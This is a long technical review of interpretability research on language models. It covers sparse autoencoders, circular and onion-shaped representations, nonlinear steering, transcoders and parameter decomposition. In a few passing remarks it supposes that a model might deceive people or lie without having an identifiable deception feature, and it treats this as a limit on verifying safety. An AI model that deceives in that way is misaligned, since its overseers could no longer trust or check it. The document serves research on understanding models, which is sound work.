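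Nobody knows the true features in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose training was restricted. In one version, the decoder directions stayed fixed at random values drawn to match the spread of real activations. In another, the decoder directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In a third, the encoder weights stayed fixed instead. The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds.

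| Version | Variance explained | Accuracy of a one-latent probe | Score for editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The editing test swaps latent values between two words to change one fact and leave others alone. For example, the model should place Paris in Japan but still expect people there to speak French. The second version did this as well as the fully trained SAE, and its labels scored almost as well, at 0.88 compared with 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests can't establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

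The criticism is fair, but "random" is too strong a word for the second version. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction that training found useful, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random start has practically no chance of having a cosine of at least 0.8 with any given feature, but a latent can be useful for editing without matching a feature that closely. When they raised the minimum cosine with the starting direction from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell to 0.681.

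The version with a fixed decoder is a cleaner test, and its editing score was much lower. Its probe did nearly as well as the trained SAE's, perhaps because some of its 73,728 latents will match almost any concept by chance. No single handicapped version matched the trained SAEs on every measure. In tests across three layers of two models, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, even with only three seeds each. Training clearly improves the scores, but a good score alone doesn't show that the latents are the network's own units.

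### Working with a dictionary that isn't unique

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way of dividing up activation space, but they don't expect it to give a universal list of what the model uses. Leask and colleagues likewise advise people to try SAEs of several sizes and keep the one that suits the task. More than one way of dividing up the same space can be useful.

This works as long as the claim is about one latent and its measured effects. OpenAI's steering results with the toxic persona latent don't depend on whether another SAE would divide the same region differently. The same is true of the occupation classifier, where people removed 55 latents and checked the accuracy. With another seed, they might have removed a different set and ended up with much the same classifier.

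Claims about the full list of latents are much less safe. Some researchers hoped to enumerate every feature in a model and so verify, say, that it would never lie. That requires a complete list, and both the seed and stitching results are evidence against having one. The number of latents for a concept may also reflect the SAE's width more than anything in the network, as when an SAE has three latents for sarcasm. And if no latent for deception is active, the model may still represent deception, because the SAE may have missed it or another latent may have absorbed it.

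An investigator could test a latent for "plural subject" without knowing the network's true units. The first test is to train three SAEs with different seeds and keep only a latent that appears in all of them. The second is to compare that latent's activity with the projection on the difference of means, one noun at a time. If the projection is high for "keys" but the latent is inactive, absorption is the likely cause, and the latent for "keys" should have a component along the plural direction.

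## Concepts that are not single directions

A concept like "plural subject" has only two values, so one number can represent it. Days of the week form a cycle. If a model put them on a line from Monday to Sunday, those two days would be the farthest apart even though Monday follows Sunday. Arranging the days in a circle puts each one between the right two neighbours, but then no single direction tracks the day, and an investigator who looks only for single directions will find only parts of the representation.

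### Days of the week on a circle

Number the days from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, and place day n on a circle of radius 1 at an angle of n/7 of a full turn. Saturday is then at 308.6°, which has the coordinates (0.62, −0.78). To find the day two days after Saturday, we rotate this point by 2/7 of a turn, or 102.9°. Rotating a point (x, y) by an angle φ gives

x′ = x cos φ − y sin φ

y′ = x sin φ + y cos φ

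Here cos φ is −0.223 and sin φ is 0.975, so the new point is (0.62, 0.78). Its angle is 51.4°, which represents Monday. On a line, 6 + 2 would give 8, and the model would need another step to turn 8 into 1.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles without searching for days in particular. They grouped sparse autoencoder latents whose decoder directions had high cosine similarity, then reconstructed activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. In GPT-2, the plots for three groups showed days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century in order around circles. The open model Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

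A circle lies in a plane, so we can always describe it with two directions. Engels and colleagues therefore needed a test for whether such a representation is a combination of two simpler ones. They call a representation *reducible* if some rotation and shift of the axes divides it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. For example, the latitude and longitude of a place are roughly independent. Two dog breeds are never active together if each breed has its own direction and a dog has only one breed.

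The weekday circle does not divide in either way. Its coordinates aren't independent, because if x is 0.62, y has to be 0.78 or −0.78. We also can't choose an axis on which most days are zero, because those days would all lie on one straight line, and a straight line passes through at most two of the seven points.

Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues measured degrees of reducibility. One score is the smallest amount of information that one coordinate gives about the other under any rotation. The other is the largest share of points that fit inside a thin straight band. Out of 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents, the groups for days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on the two scores combined. They are unsure why they didn't find more interpretable groups. The scores depend only on where activations lie, so a high rank doesn't show that the network uses a circle.

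To test whether models use these circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 such questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. Both did better on a similar task with months, where Mistral answered 125 of 144 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 143. GPT-2 failed at both tasks despite having the circles.

Engels and colleagues then trained a probe to find the circle at the token that names the day. They moved the activation to the point for a different day and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average, so that the rest of the activation no longer encoded the original day. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They also tried points throughout the plane, including some far from the circle, and found that the angle encoded the day.

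This explains why adding vectors can be the wrong way to steer such a representation. Adding Monday's vector, (0.62, 0.78), to a Saturday activation gives about (1.25, 0), which is at Sunday's angle.

### Does the model rotate the circle?

The interventions show that later layers read the day from the circle, but they don't show that the model adds two days by rotating it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B has the weekday circle at the token that names the day. Instead of rotating the circle, though, the model computes the answer with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary sums. For "two days after Saturday", it adds 6 and 2 to get 8, then converts 8 to Monday.

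The best evidence comes from patching between tasks. When Feucht and colleagues patched the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", the month that corresponds to 14. When they patched in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model output 14 or sometimes 114, but never a month.

The patching also showed where the model fails on questions such as "twenty months after October", which it often gets wrong. In 63% of patches from questions it had answered incorrectly, the addition prompt still produced the correct sum (30 in this example). So the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month. Its accuracy on months was 100% when the sum was 12 or less and 55% when it was higher. If the model worked by rotating a circle, there would be no obvious reason for its accuracy to drop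 when the count passes December.

Circles do play a part in the addition, but their periods are numbers such as 2, 5 and 10, not 7 or 12. The number 8, for example, is 3/5 of a turn around the circle with period 5 and 4/5 of a turn around the one with period 10. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these circles on ordinary addition and could then use them to steer answers about days, months and hours. So the network seems to compute with multi-dimensional representations, but not the ones that look most natural for the task. The study covers only one model, and Mistral may work differently.

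### A ring or seven spokes

If the seven days of the week lie on a circle, the positions between them may also have meaning. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral placed "very early on Monday" slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the circle might represent time continuously.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports the same kind of shift in Llama 3.1 8B, but it was at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size. A further test used prompts that stop just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two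 hours, so the model stores the time of day outside the plane.

When prompts left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed close to one day's angle, so uncertainty didn't fill the gaps between days either. When Gupta and colleagues steered around the circle at an early layer, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states, arranged like spokes. Weekdays are discrete, though, and the study leaves open whether a continuous concept such as colour would give the same result.

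The spokes weaken the circle as a counterexample to the idea that concepts are single directions. The model could be described as having seven directions in one plane, one per day, with a shorter vector meaning less certainty about the day. The reducibility test can't rule out this description, because seven isolated points at the corners of a heptagon also count as hard to reduce.

### Onion codes

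A linear probe can read a circle's two coordinates, but Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a code for which linear probes fail. They trained recurrent networks to repeat up to nine random tokens from a set of 30. These networks read one token at a time and keep what they have read in a single state vector.

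Networks with 512 or more numbers in their state stored each sequence position in its own set of directions. When Csordás and colleagues swapped one position's directions between two sequences, these networks repeated the expected sequence at least 91% of the time. In networks with 48 or 64 numbers, the same intervention almost never worked, although without it these networks repeated at least 95% of sequences correctly.

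The small networks instead give every position the same directions and distinguish positions by size. For example, let token a be (1, 0) and token b be (0, 1), and let the network multiply the first token by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. The sequence "a b a" then becomes

(1, 0) + 0.1 (0, 1) + 0.01 (1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

The largest part is a, so the network outputs a. It then receives a as its next input and subtracts it, which leaves (0.01, 0.1). Now b is the largest part, and subtracting it leaves only the last a. Csordás and colleagues call this an *onion representation* because the network has to peel off each layer to read the next.

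They tested this explanation by learning a vector for each token and a scale for each position. To change the token at a position, they added the difference between the new and old token vectors, multiplied by that position's scale. In the example, changing the second token from b to a adds 0.1 × (1, −1), which gives (1.11, 0), the code for "a a a". This intervention produced the right sequence 83% of the time in the smallest networks and 87% in the next smallest.

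No direction in this code tracks "the second token is a", because (1, 0) stands for the token a in every position. Garg and colleagues separate the claim that a network stores concepts by adding vectors from the claim that a linear probe can read them back. People often combine the two under the linear hypothesis. An onion code satisfies the first claim but not the second. It also breaks the rule that a longer vector means more of the same concept, because a longer vector for the token a means that the token came earlier.

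The onion intervention also worked on the large networks, which have separate directions for each position, so its success alone doesn't show that a network uses an onion code. The case for the small networks is stronger because the linear interventions failed there. Onion codes are also a special solution, since the network can read the tokens only in order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that large language models face a similar pressure to compress, but they didn't test any.

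### How a sparse autoencoder represents a curve

Each SAE latent has a straight direction, but a group of latents can represent a curve. Suppose the weekday circle is centred at (2, 2), so all its coordinates are positive. Two latents along (1, 0) and (0, 1) can then reconstruct every day. Their values are 2.62 and 1.22 for Saturday, and 2.62 and 2.78 for Monday. Both latents are always active, and neither represents a particular day. Alternatively, the SAE could have seven latents, each pointing at one day, with only one active at a time.

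In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call the first solution *capture* and the second *tiling*. A *manifold* here is a curve or surface on which a concept's values lie. They prove that capture works for an idealised SAE if a small enough group of latents spans the manifold, the reconstruction error is low and no two latents point in very similar directions. For a manifold that spans two dimensions, the cosine similarity between any two latents' directions must be below 1/3. Tiling breaks this condition because latents for neighbouring patches tend to point in similar directions. The pressure for sparsity also favours tiling, for much the same reason that it favours splitting a broad latent into narrow ones.

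Bhalla and colleagues tested which solution SAEs learn, using synthetic activations made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, doughnuts and Möbius strips. Each activation was a 128-dimensional sum of points on a few of these shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and varied k, the number of latents that could be active at once. A small k led to what they call *shattering*, in which different latents covered different parts of a shape. Near k = 4, a small group of latents captured each shape. A larger k led to what they call *dilution*, in which many redundant latents were active at each point and no small group accounted for the shape.

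So an SAE can capture a curved shape if k suits it. But a real model's activations probably contain shapes of many dimensions, and the investigator doesn't know those dimensions in advance. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on activations from Llama 3.1 8B and found dilution on average, meaning that reconstructing a manifold well took many more latents than the manifold had dimensions. To represent calendar years, most of the SAEs used some latents that responded to the last digit, and so were active for one year in each decade, and others that responded to the decade itself.

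Goodfire, the company behind this work, also describes it in *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, using temperature as an example. One latent, labeled "Cold weather and its effects", is active at one end of the curve, and a latent for extreme heat is active at the other. Both labels may be right, but an investigator could not tell from either one that the two latents cover parts of the same curve.

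Bhalla and colleagues suggest that tiling explains part of the disagreement between SAEs trained with different seeds, because there are many equally good ways to divide a curve into patches. This fits the earlier synthetic experiment, in which SAEs recovered the same plane in every run but divided it differently. Tiling doesn't explain all the disagreement, since some of the latents that differed between runs had no obvious connection to a curve.

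### Noticing that several latents belong together

Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the cosine similarity of their directions. This method found the weekday circle, but it can miss latents that belong together, because two latents that jointly capture a plane may be at right angles, as may two that tile distant parts of a curve. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which latents are active at the same time. Latents that jointly capture a manifold tend to be active together, while those that tile it tend not to be.

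Simple counts of joint activity can mislead, because a latent that is active on most text will coincide with nearly everything. Bhalla and colleagues therefore fitted a model from the physics of magnets, the Ising model, which gives each pattern of activity the probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

where s_i is 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't, and the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The number h_i accounts for how often latent i is active overall, and J_ij measures the direct link between latents i and j once the others are taken into account. With two latents and both h values at zero, a J of 0.5 makes it 2.7 times as likely that the latents agree as that they differ. A J of −0.5 does the reverse. An investigator should look for strong links of either sign, because positive ones suggest capture, negative ones suggest shattering, and a mixture suggests dilution.

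In a test with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, these links separated the groups clearly, while cosine similarity did not. Measuring how often one latent is active when another is active also worked well. The test was small, and Bhalla and colleagues had used labelled data to choose the nine latents. Without labels, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They still regard grouping latents after training as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the links less clear.

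An investigator could start with latents whose labels read like values on one scale, and check whether they are active over neighbouring ranges of values. They could then reconstruct activations from that group alone and see whether the values come out in order. The last step is to move an activation along the curve and check that the output changes to match. This step is important because, in the weekday results, a smooth curve passed through the averages even though the positions between them were empty.

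### One direction that steers four tasks

The counterexamples so far involve cyclic concepts or small recurrent networks, so they don't rule out that ordinary steering in language models is linear. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) tested this with two experiments on language models.

In the first, Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single direction v and four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding α₁v to the activations steers the model towards only the first task, adding α₂v steers it towards only the second, and so on. One of the tasks is to write responses with negative sentiment. The result contradicts *intensity as scaling*, under which a stronger push towards negative sentiment would make the text more negative instead of switching the model to a different task.

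In the second experiment, adding a vector v₁ steers the model toward one task and adding v₂ steers it toward another, but adding v₁ + v₂ steers it toward a third, unrelated task. This contradicts *composition as addition*, under which the sum should produce both of the original behaviours at once.

A few neurons are enough to produce both effects, as a toy network shows. Let s be the strength of the push. The expression

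ReLU(s − 1) − 2 ReLU(s − 2) + ReLU(s − 3)

is 1 when s is 2 and 0 when s is 4. Moving all three thresholds up by 2 gives an expression that is 0 at s = 2 and 1 at s = 4. If each expression controls a different task, the same direction steers for one task at the lower strength and the other at the higher strength.

For the second effect, let p and q be the amounts of v₁ and v₂, and let the network control three tasks with

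t₁ = ReLU(p − q), t₂ = ReLU(q − p), t₃ = ReLU(p + q − 1)

Adding v₁ alone sets p = 1 and q = 0, which turns on only the first task. Adding v₂ alone turns on only the second. Adding both sets p and q to 1, so t₁ and t₂ are 0 and t₃ is 1.

In this toy network, a linear probe could still read p and q perfectly, so steering can have nonlinear effects even when concepts are stored linearly. Hewitt's experiments count most directly against the assumption that later layers respond linearly to a direction. They provide less evidence about how a model stores concepts without steering.

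### Are optimised vectors unnatural?

Hewitt searched for vectors with these odd properties, and the model may never produce anything like them by itself. Gradient descent has a lot of freedom in such a search. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* reports that, in a small chat model whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, hundreds of optimised vectors at right angles to one another all made the model write code. The model probably doesn't have 800 separate units for writing code. When so many directions work for one task, it is less surprising that a search can find one that works for four.

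Hewitt anticipates the objection and sees no reason to call other steering vectors more natural. An average of activations in a high-dimensional space is also an odd object, and Hewitt argues that optimised vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text. Hewitt accepts that some definition of naturalness may exclude these counterexamples, but thinks anyone who believes naturalness matters should provide that definition and show that it excludes them.

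The evidence from steering performance is mixed. In AxBench, a steering vector trained by gradient descent scored much lower than the difference of means, but ReFT-r1, which also trains its direction, scored much higher. The result therefore depends on the training objective. Better steering also wouldn't show that the model itself uses a direction, because adding the direction can work well through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

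We could reasonably call a push natural if the projections it produces also occur in ordinary text and the activation as a whole looks ordinary. We could then check whether a difference-of-means vector for a familiar concept ever changes tasks within that range. If it never did, the objection would be a good defence of linear storage in normal use.

It would be a weaker defence of steering in practice, because people often steer outside that range, where vectors from other methods also have unintended effects. For example, steering Qwen's latent for AI disclaimers in either direction removed the disclaimers, though damage to the text may partly explain this.

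### Weak and strong claims

Smith's *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) makes the same distinction as Lee and colleagues between the weak form of the linear hypothesis (some concepts are directions) and the strong form (all of them are). The onion codes refute the strong form as a claim about neural networks in general, but someone could still defend it for large transformers. The weekday circle is weaker evidence against the strong form, because Engels and colleagues themselves describe it as linear in that it lies in a flat plane. It does count against the narrower claim that every concept needs only one dimension.

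None of this refutes the weak form, which Hewitt doesn't dispute. Probes and steering vectors work too often for linear structure to be an accident. Hewitt argues against a claim between the weak and strong forms, that linearity is reliable enough to build safety work on without checking each case. The steering experiments are good evidence against that claim, even if the vectors are unnatural, because a safety method also has to work in unusual conditions.

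For "plural subject", the investigator needs only the weak form, but has to check that it holds for this direction. The investigator should steer at several strengths within the range that ordinary sentences produce and confirm that "are" becomes steadily more likely, then add a second direction, such as one for past tense, and check that the model writes "were".

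## Structure in the activations and computation in the weights

GPT-2's activations arrange the days of the week in a circle even though the model can't add days, so a clear pattern in the activations may have little to do with how the network computes its answers. Researchers train sparse autoencoders on activations alone, so the training doesn't distinguish patterns that later layers use from those they ignore.

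*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 post written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that this problem is general. It distinguishes "features of the activations", which summarise patterns in the activations, from "features of the model", which the network uses in its computation. Only features of the model could belong to a true basis.

### Patterns that come from the data

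In a simple version of the post's first example, a network takes two numbers, x and y, and adds them. In all of its data, y equals x², so every input lies on a parabola. An investigator who plotted the activations would find the parabola, and an SAE could learn a latent for each short stretch of it. But the network doesn't use the relation between x and y, and would add 3 and 1 the same way it adds 3 and 9.

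Real text contains far more relations than any model can use. Many of them survive in the activations, because the network computes its activations from the text. Describing the activations completely could therefore be harder than describing what the network does.

Even when the network does use a pattern in its activations, it may divide that pattern up differently than an SAE does. The post describes a hypothetical curve in ten dimensions that an SAE covers with 500 latents while the network uses only 100 directions. The network's directions might be widely spaced over most of the curve and closely spaced in the few places that matter to later layers. Nobody could find those places by looking only at the curve.

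Sparsity is also a poor guide to which description the network uses. It can lead an SAE to merge colour and shape into latents such as "blue square", but it doesn't always. If an activation represents every pairing of three colours with three shapes, a dictionary of pairs needs nine active latents, while separate colours and shapes need only six. In either case, the researchers point out in a reply below the post, the network could be using the less sparse description because it suits the later layers better.

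The post's last example concerns by-products of the network's computation. Suppose three neurons compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2), and the next layer adds them with weights 1, 2 and 2. For x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 the sum is 0, 1, 4 and 9, so it approximates x². Later layers receive only this sum, so (1, 2, 2) is the only direction that matters to them. This direction doesn't stand out in the activations, which vary most along roughly (1, 0.77, 0.28) when x is spread evenly between 0 and 3. That direction gives the first neuron the most weight instead of the least.

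In a larger version, a layer of 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 such functions, each using ten neurons. An SAE would find many directions for each function, and the text that most activates them might look sensible because these directions all relate to the same task. But almost none of the directions would match the one the next layer reads.

### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

Lucius Bushnaq, who helped develop the weight-based methods described below, constructed an example in which no single dictionary is right, even though a linear probe could read every feature. In it, a language model has directions for a thousand animals in a fifty-dimensional space. The directions for fifty attributes, such as size and furriness, span the same space, so each animal direction is a weighted sum of attribute directions. Some circuits read the animal directions to look up facts, such as those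 about elephants, while others read the attribute directions to infer, for example, that a furry animal may trigger someone's allergies. The model might also use the size direction for houses and economies.

Suppose size is the direction (1, 0), furriness is (0, 1) and elephant is (0.8, −0.6). We can write an elephant's activation as one unit of elephant, or as 0.8 of size and −0.6 of furriness. Adding the two descriptions together gives (1.6, −1.2), which is twice the real activation. Halving every value corrects the sum, but then the dictionary gives elephant a value of 0.5, while the circuit for elephant facts reads a value of 1.

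Any choice of dictionary therefore complicates some of the circuits in a diagram of the full model. If the dictionary contains animals, the elephant circuit has one connection, but a circuit that reads size has small connections to a thousand animals. If it contains attributes, the size circuit is simple, but the elephant circuit has fifty connections. A dictionary with both at half strength complicates every circuit. Each concept still has a direction, as the linear representation hypothesis requires, but the activation is no longer the sum of all the concepts that the circuits read.

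Some readers objected that such a model has no real concept of an elephant, since it can't represent one apart from its attributes. On this view the attributes are the true units. Bushnaq replied that some circuits respond to the elephant direction in particular, which a diagram made of attributes would not show. The model could also represent a tiny elephant by adding "tiny" to "elephant", with interference of about 1/√50, or 0.14. The reply seems right if a unit is whatever the circuits read, but the example is hypothetical. Bushnaq expects such cases to be common in real models because separate circuits have little reason to share a dictionary, but this is a guess.

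### Computation without explicit features

A network may also do things that it doesn't represent explicitly anywhere. Smith argues this in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of *tacit* representation. A chess program could store the rule for how knights move and look it up when needed. Or it could have many separate circuits that together produce only legal knight moves, so that an investigator searching for the rule would find nothing.

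Smith also discusses AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. If AlphaZero prefers a move because a long search rated it slightly better, it may not store that reason anywhere. The example shows that a system can act on something it never represents explicitly. It is weaker evidence about language models, because AlphaZero's search runs outside its network, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal search of this kind inside a language model's weights.

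Even when a concept has an explicit direction, most of the computation behind it can remain unexplained. A latent for Arabic might just detect Arabic letters, or it might depend on grammar, which would take much more explaining. A network might also count how many times it has repeated some internal step. That count would be a valid feature, but the texts that activate it most would probably have nothing obvious in common.

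Smith found a related problem with latents for grammatical number in small Pythia models. Several latents seemed to represent whether a noun was singular or plural within the circuits for relative clauses, but the passages that activated them most across the whole dataset suggested much more specific meanings. An investigator searching the labels for "plural subject" could easily miss them.

The argument gives another reason to doubt that a full list of features could show a model to be safe, since a model might deceive people without having a feature for deception. It isn't an argument against finding some features and using them, as Smith, who was working on SAEs at the time, also says. Smith thinks a clear counterexample would be a mechanism that is hard to describe in terms of directions with specific functions.

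### Transcoders and other replies

Several readers of the Apollo post replied that causal tests already solve the problem. If steering along a direction changes the output, the network must be sensitive to it, and if ablating the direction changes nothing, it may just be a pattern in the data. These tests would show that the parabola is such a pattern, but they wouldn't show which dictionary the network uses, because a direction close to a real feature would also pass them.

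Another reader thought the mismatch mattered less than the post suggests. If an SAE has latents for "red square" and "red circle", an investigator still learns that the model represents red things, and can add up the effects of both latents. The researchers replied that the same defence would work for neurons, which describe a layer's activations exactly and can be combined to give every feature in the layer. The whole task is to work out which combinations the network uses, so anyone who needs later layers to do that has conceded the point. The researchers also acknowledged that their argument isn't decisive, which is why they put "may be" in the title.

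Gradients are one way to include the computation. In the x² example, the gradient of the output with respect to the three neurons is (1, 2, 2) for every input, so it gives the right direction immediately.

A *transcoder* learns a step of the network's computation. It has the same encoder and decoder structure as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input instead of reconstructing the input. Each latent therefore describes part of what the block does, which is to write one direction to the residual stream when another is present. In the x² example, a transcoder only has to predict the final sum, so it doesn't have to describe the neuron directions that later layers don't use. A *cross-layer transcoder* has latents that read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the outputs of that layer's MLP block and all later ones.

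But transcoders don't remove every pattern that comes from the data. If an MLP block only rotates the plane that contains the parabola, its output also lies on a parabola, and a transcoder can predict that output with one latent for each stretch of the curve. The researchers behind the post agree that ordinary transcoders share this problem. A transcoder also replaces the block with a wider network of a different form, which may compute the same output in different steps.

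### Splitting up the weights

The network that adds x and y needs only the weights (1, 1), whatever curve its inputs lie on. *Parameter decomposition* therefore starts from the weights. It treats all of a network's weights as one long vector θ and splits that into components of the same length:

θ = θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃ + …

A component can involve many neurons and several layers. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue using a single mechanism. They expect one component to contain that mechanism. Removing the component should change the network's output on inputs that require the fact and leave its other outputs unchanged.

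Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) aims to split a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and each input should need as few of them as possible. APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output for a given input, then runs the network with only the sum of the k largest contributors as its weights. Training adjusts the components to make this reduced network's output match the original's. A further penalty favours components that use few directions in few layers.

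Braun and colleagues tested APD on three small networks with known mechanisms. One was the toy model of superposition from 2022, where APD found a separate component for each input feature. The other two computed more functions than they had neurons, and one of them spread each function over several layers. APD separated these functions too, with small errors. But each component takes as much memory as the entire network, and the method worked only for a narrow range of settings. The investigator also has to choose k in advance, which is hard when the network's mechanisms are unknown.

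*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) removed these obstacles by splitting each weight matrix into *subcomponents* of the form uvᵀ. Each subcomponent takes the dot product of the activation with v and multiplies u by the result, so it reads along v and writes along u. If v is (1, 0) and u is (0, 2), the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 6). The reading directions don't have to form a dictionary for the activations, so one subcomponent could read "elephant" and another "size".

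Instead of choosing k, the method trains a second network to predict each subcomponent's *causal importance*, g, for each input. This is 0 if one can remove the subcomponent without changing the output, and 1 if it has to stay. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 0.2 and r is 0.5, the subcomponent keeps 60% of its strength. The output has to stay the same under these random reductions, while a penalty pushes every g towards zero.

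Reducing the subcomponents by different amounts is a much stricter test than removing all the unneeded ones together. Suppose one subcomponent adds 1 to a score and another subtracts 1. Removing either one alone changes the score, so the method has to mark both as important. Removing both together leaves the score unchanged, so a test that did only that might miss them. The method recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's test networks and in two harder ones that APD couldn't handle in practice.

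### Decomposing a small language model

Random reductions can miss a combination that would do a lot of damage. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added an adversary that uses gradients to look for the reductions that change the output most. They call the method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. Goodfire led the work. The objective has five terms:

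L = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_random + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_remainder

The first two terms measure how much the output changes under adversarial and random reductions. The importance term sums a power of the g values, so that each token needs few subcomponents. The remainder term shrinks the part of the original weights that the subcomponents leave out.

The frequency term discourages subcomponents that perform several unrelated functions. Apart from a constant factor, a subcomponent that is fully important on n tokens adds n log₂(1 + n) to the penalty. One that performs two functions, on three tokens each, adds 6 log₂ 7, or about 16.8. Two subcomponents that perform one function each add 3 log₂ 4 each, or 12 in total, so splitting the functions gives a lower penalty.

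The team applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents. The method used about 10,000 of them, with an average of 205 needed per token. When the model ran with only the subcomponents marked as important, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the reduced version was missing a good deal of the original's ability.

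When the team replaced all four MLP blocks with their reconstructions, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts. However, VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train on one block at a time. VPD no longer had a clear advantage once the team matched the training objectives, though it still did better when they tested each method on an objective it hadn't been trained on.

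The evidence on splitting is stronger. When the team varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, VPD used 6,500 to 7,000 each time, while transcoders used nearly every latent they had. The strict removal test explains why. Suppose one mechanism raises the score of "are" by 1 for any plural subject. A method that ran only the chosen parts could create a separate copy of this mechanism for each noun and activate one copy at a time. VPD's test would also switch on some of the other copies, and each could add to the score, making the output wrong. The stable count removes one way in which a dictionary's size determines its contents, though it doesn't show that every run finds the same subcomponents.

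VPD also splits attention layers, where a single computation can spread over several heads. In the second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together produced much of the attention to recent tokens, across several heads. Removing that query subcomponent greatly reduced this attention, while removing any other query subcomponent made little difference.

### Six subcomponents or 150

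After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched in two ways for the subcomponents behind this prediction. In one search, the chosen subcomponents only had to produce "her" by themselves, and six were enough. These form two pathways. One carries the information that a princess is female to the word "lost", and the other responds to the verb and makes a pronoun more likely. In the other search, the prediction also had to hold under random and adversarial reductions of all the other subcomponents, which took 150.

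| Condition | Probability of "her" with the six | Probability of "her" with the 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen subcomponents active | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| The others reduced at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| The others reduced by an adversary | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six parts do better alone than the whole model does because they leave out the parts that favour other words, so they are an incomplete account of its behaviour. Many methods for finding circuits test only whether the chosen parts are sufficient, so Bushnaq and colleagues think those methods' results may also be incomplete. Someone repairing a wrong pronoun would want to know about the competing pathways as well.

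The two pathways are still informative. Removing the main attention subcomponent of the "princess" pathway from the full model changed the model's top prediction to "his". For "The prince lost", the corresponding subcomponents responded to both sexes, which suggests that the model predicts "his" unless something indicates a woman. However, one subcomponent in the "princess" pathway was active on scientific text as well as female names, so the units aren't always specific to one concept.

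The team also changed what one subcomponent writes so that the model would complete emoticons with an "o". The edit worked, with some side effects, though the researchers say they picked a favourable case. LoRA finetuning on ten examples had fewer side effects than the edit on nearby text but more on other text. With 947 examples, it had fewer on both. In *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, training worked better when the author restricted it to the one subcomponent whose description mentioned only German. These results are evidence that subcomponents can guide an edit, but they don't show that subcomponents are the model's real units.

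The most serious weakness is in the test that is supposed to distinguish VPD from other methods. The adversary changed the output distribution by a KL divergence of 0.83 with 20 steps of search and 40.2 with 320 steps, where zero would mean no change. So removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents ruins the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think perfect robustness is desirable, because an adversary can exploit tiny stray effects that would never matter in practice, but they have no rule for how much robustness is enough. Their diagrams of the "princess" prediction also show only how strongly one part influenced another on that sentence, which isn't enough to recompute the prediction.

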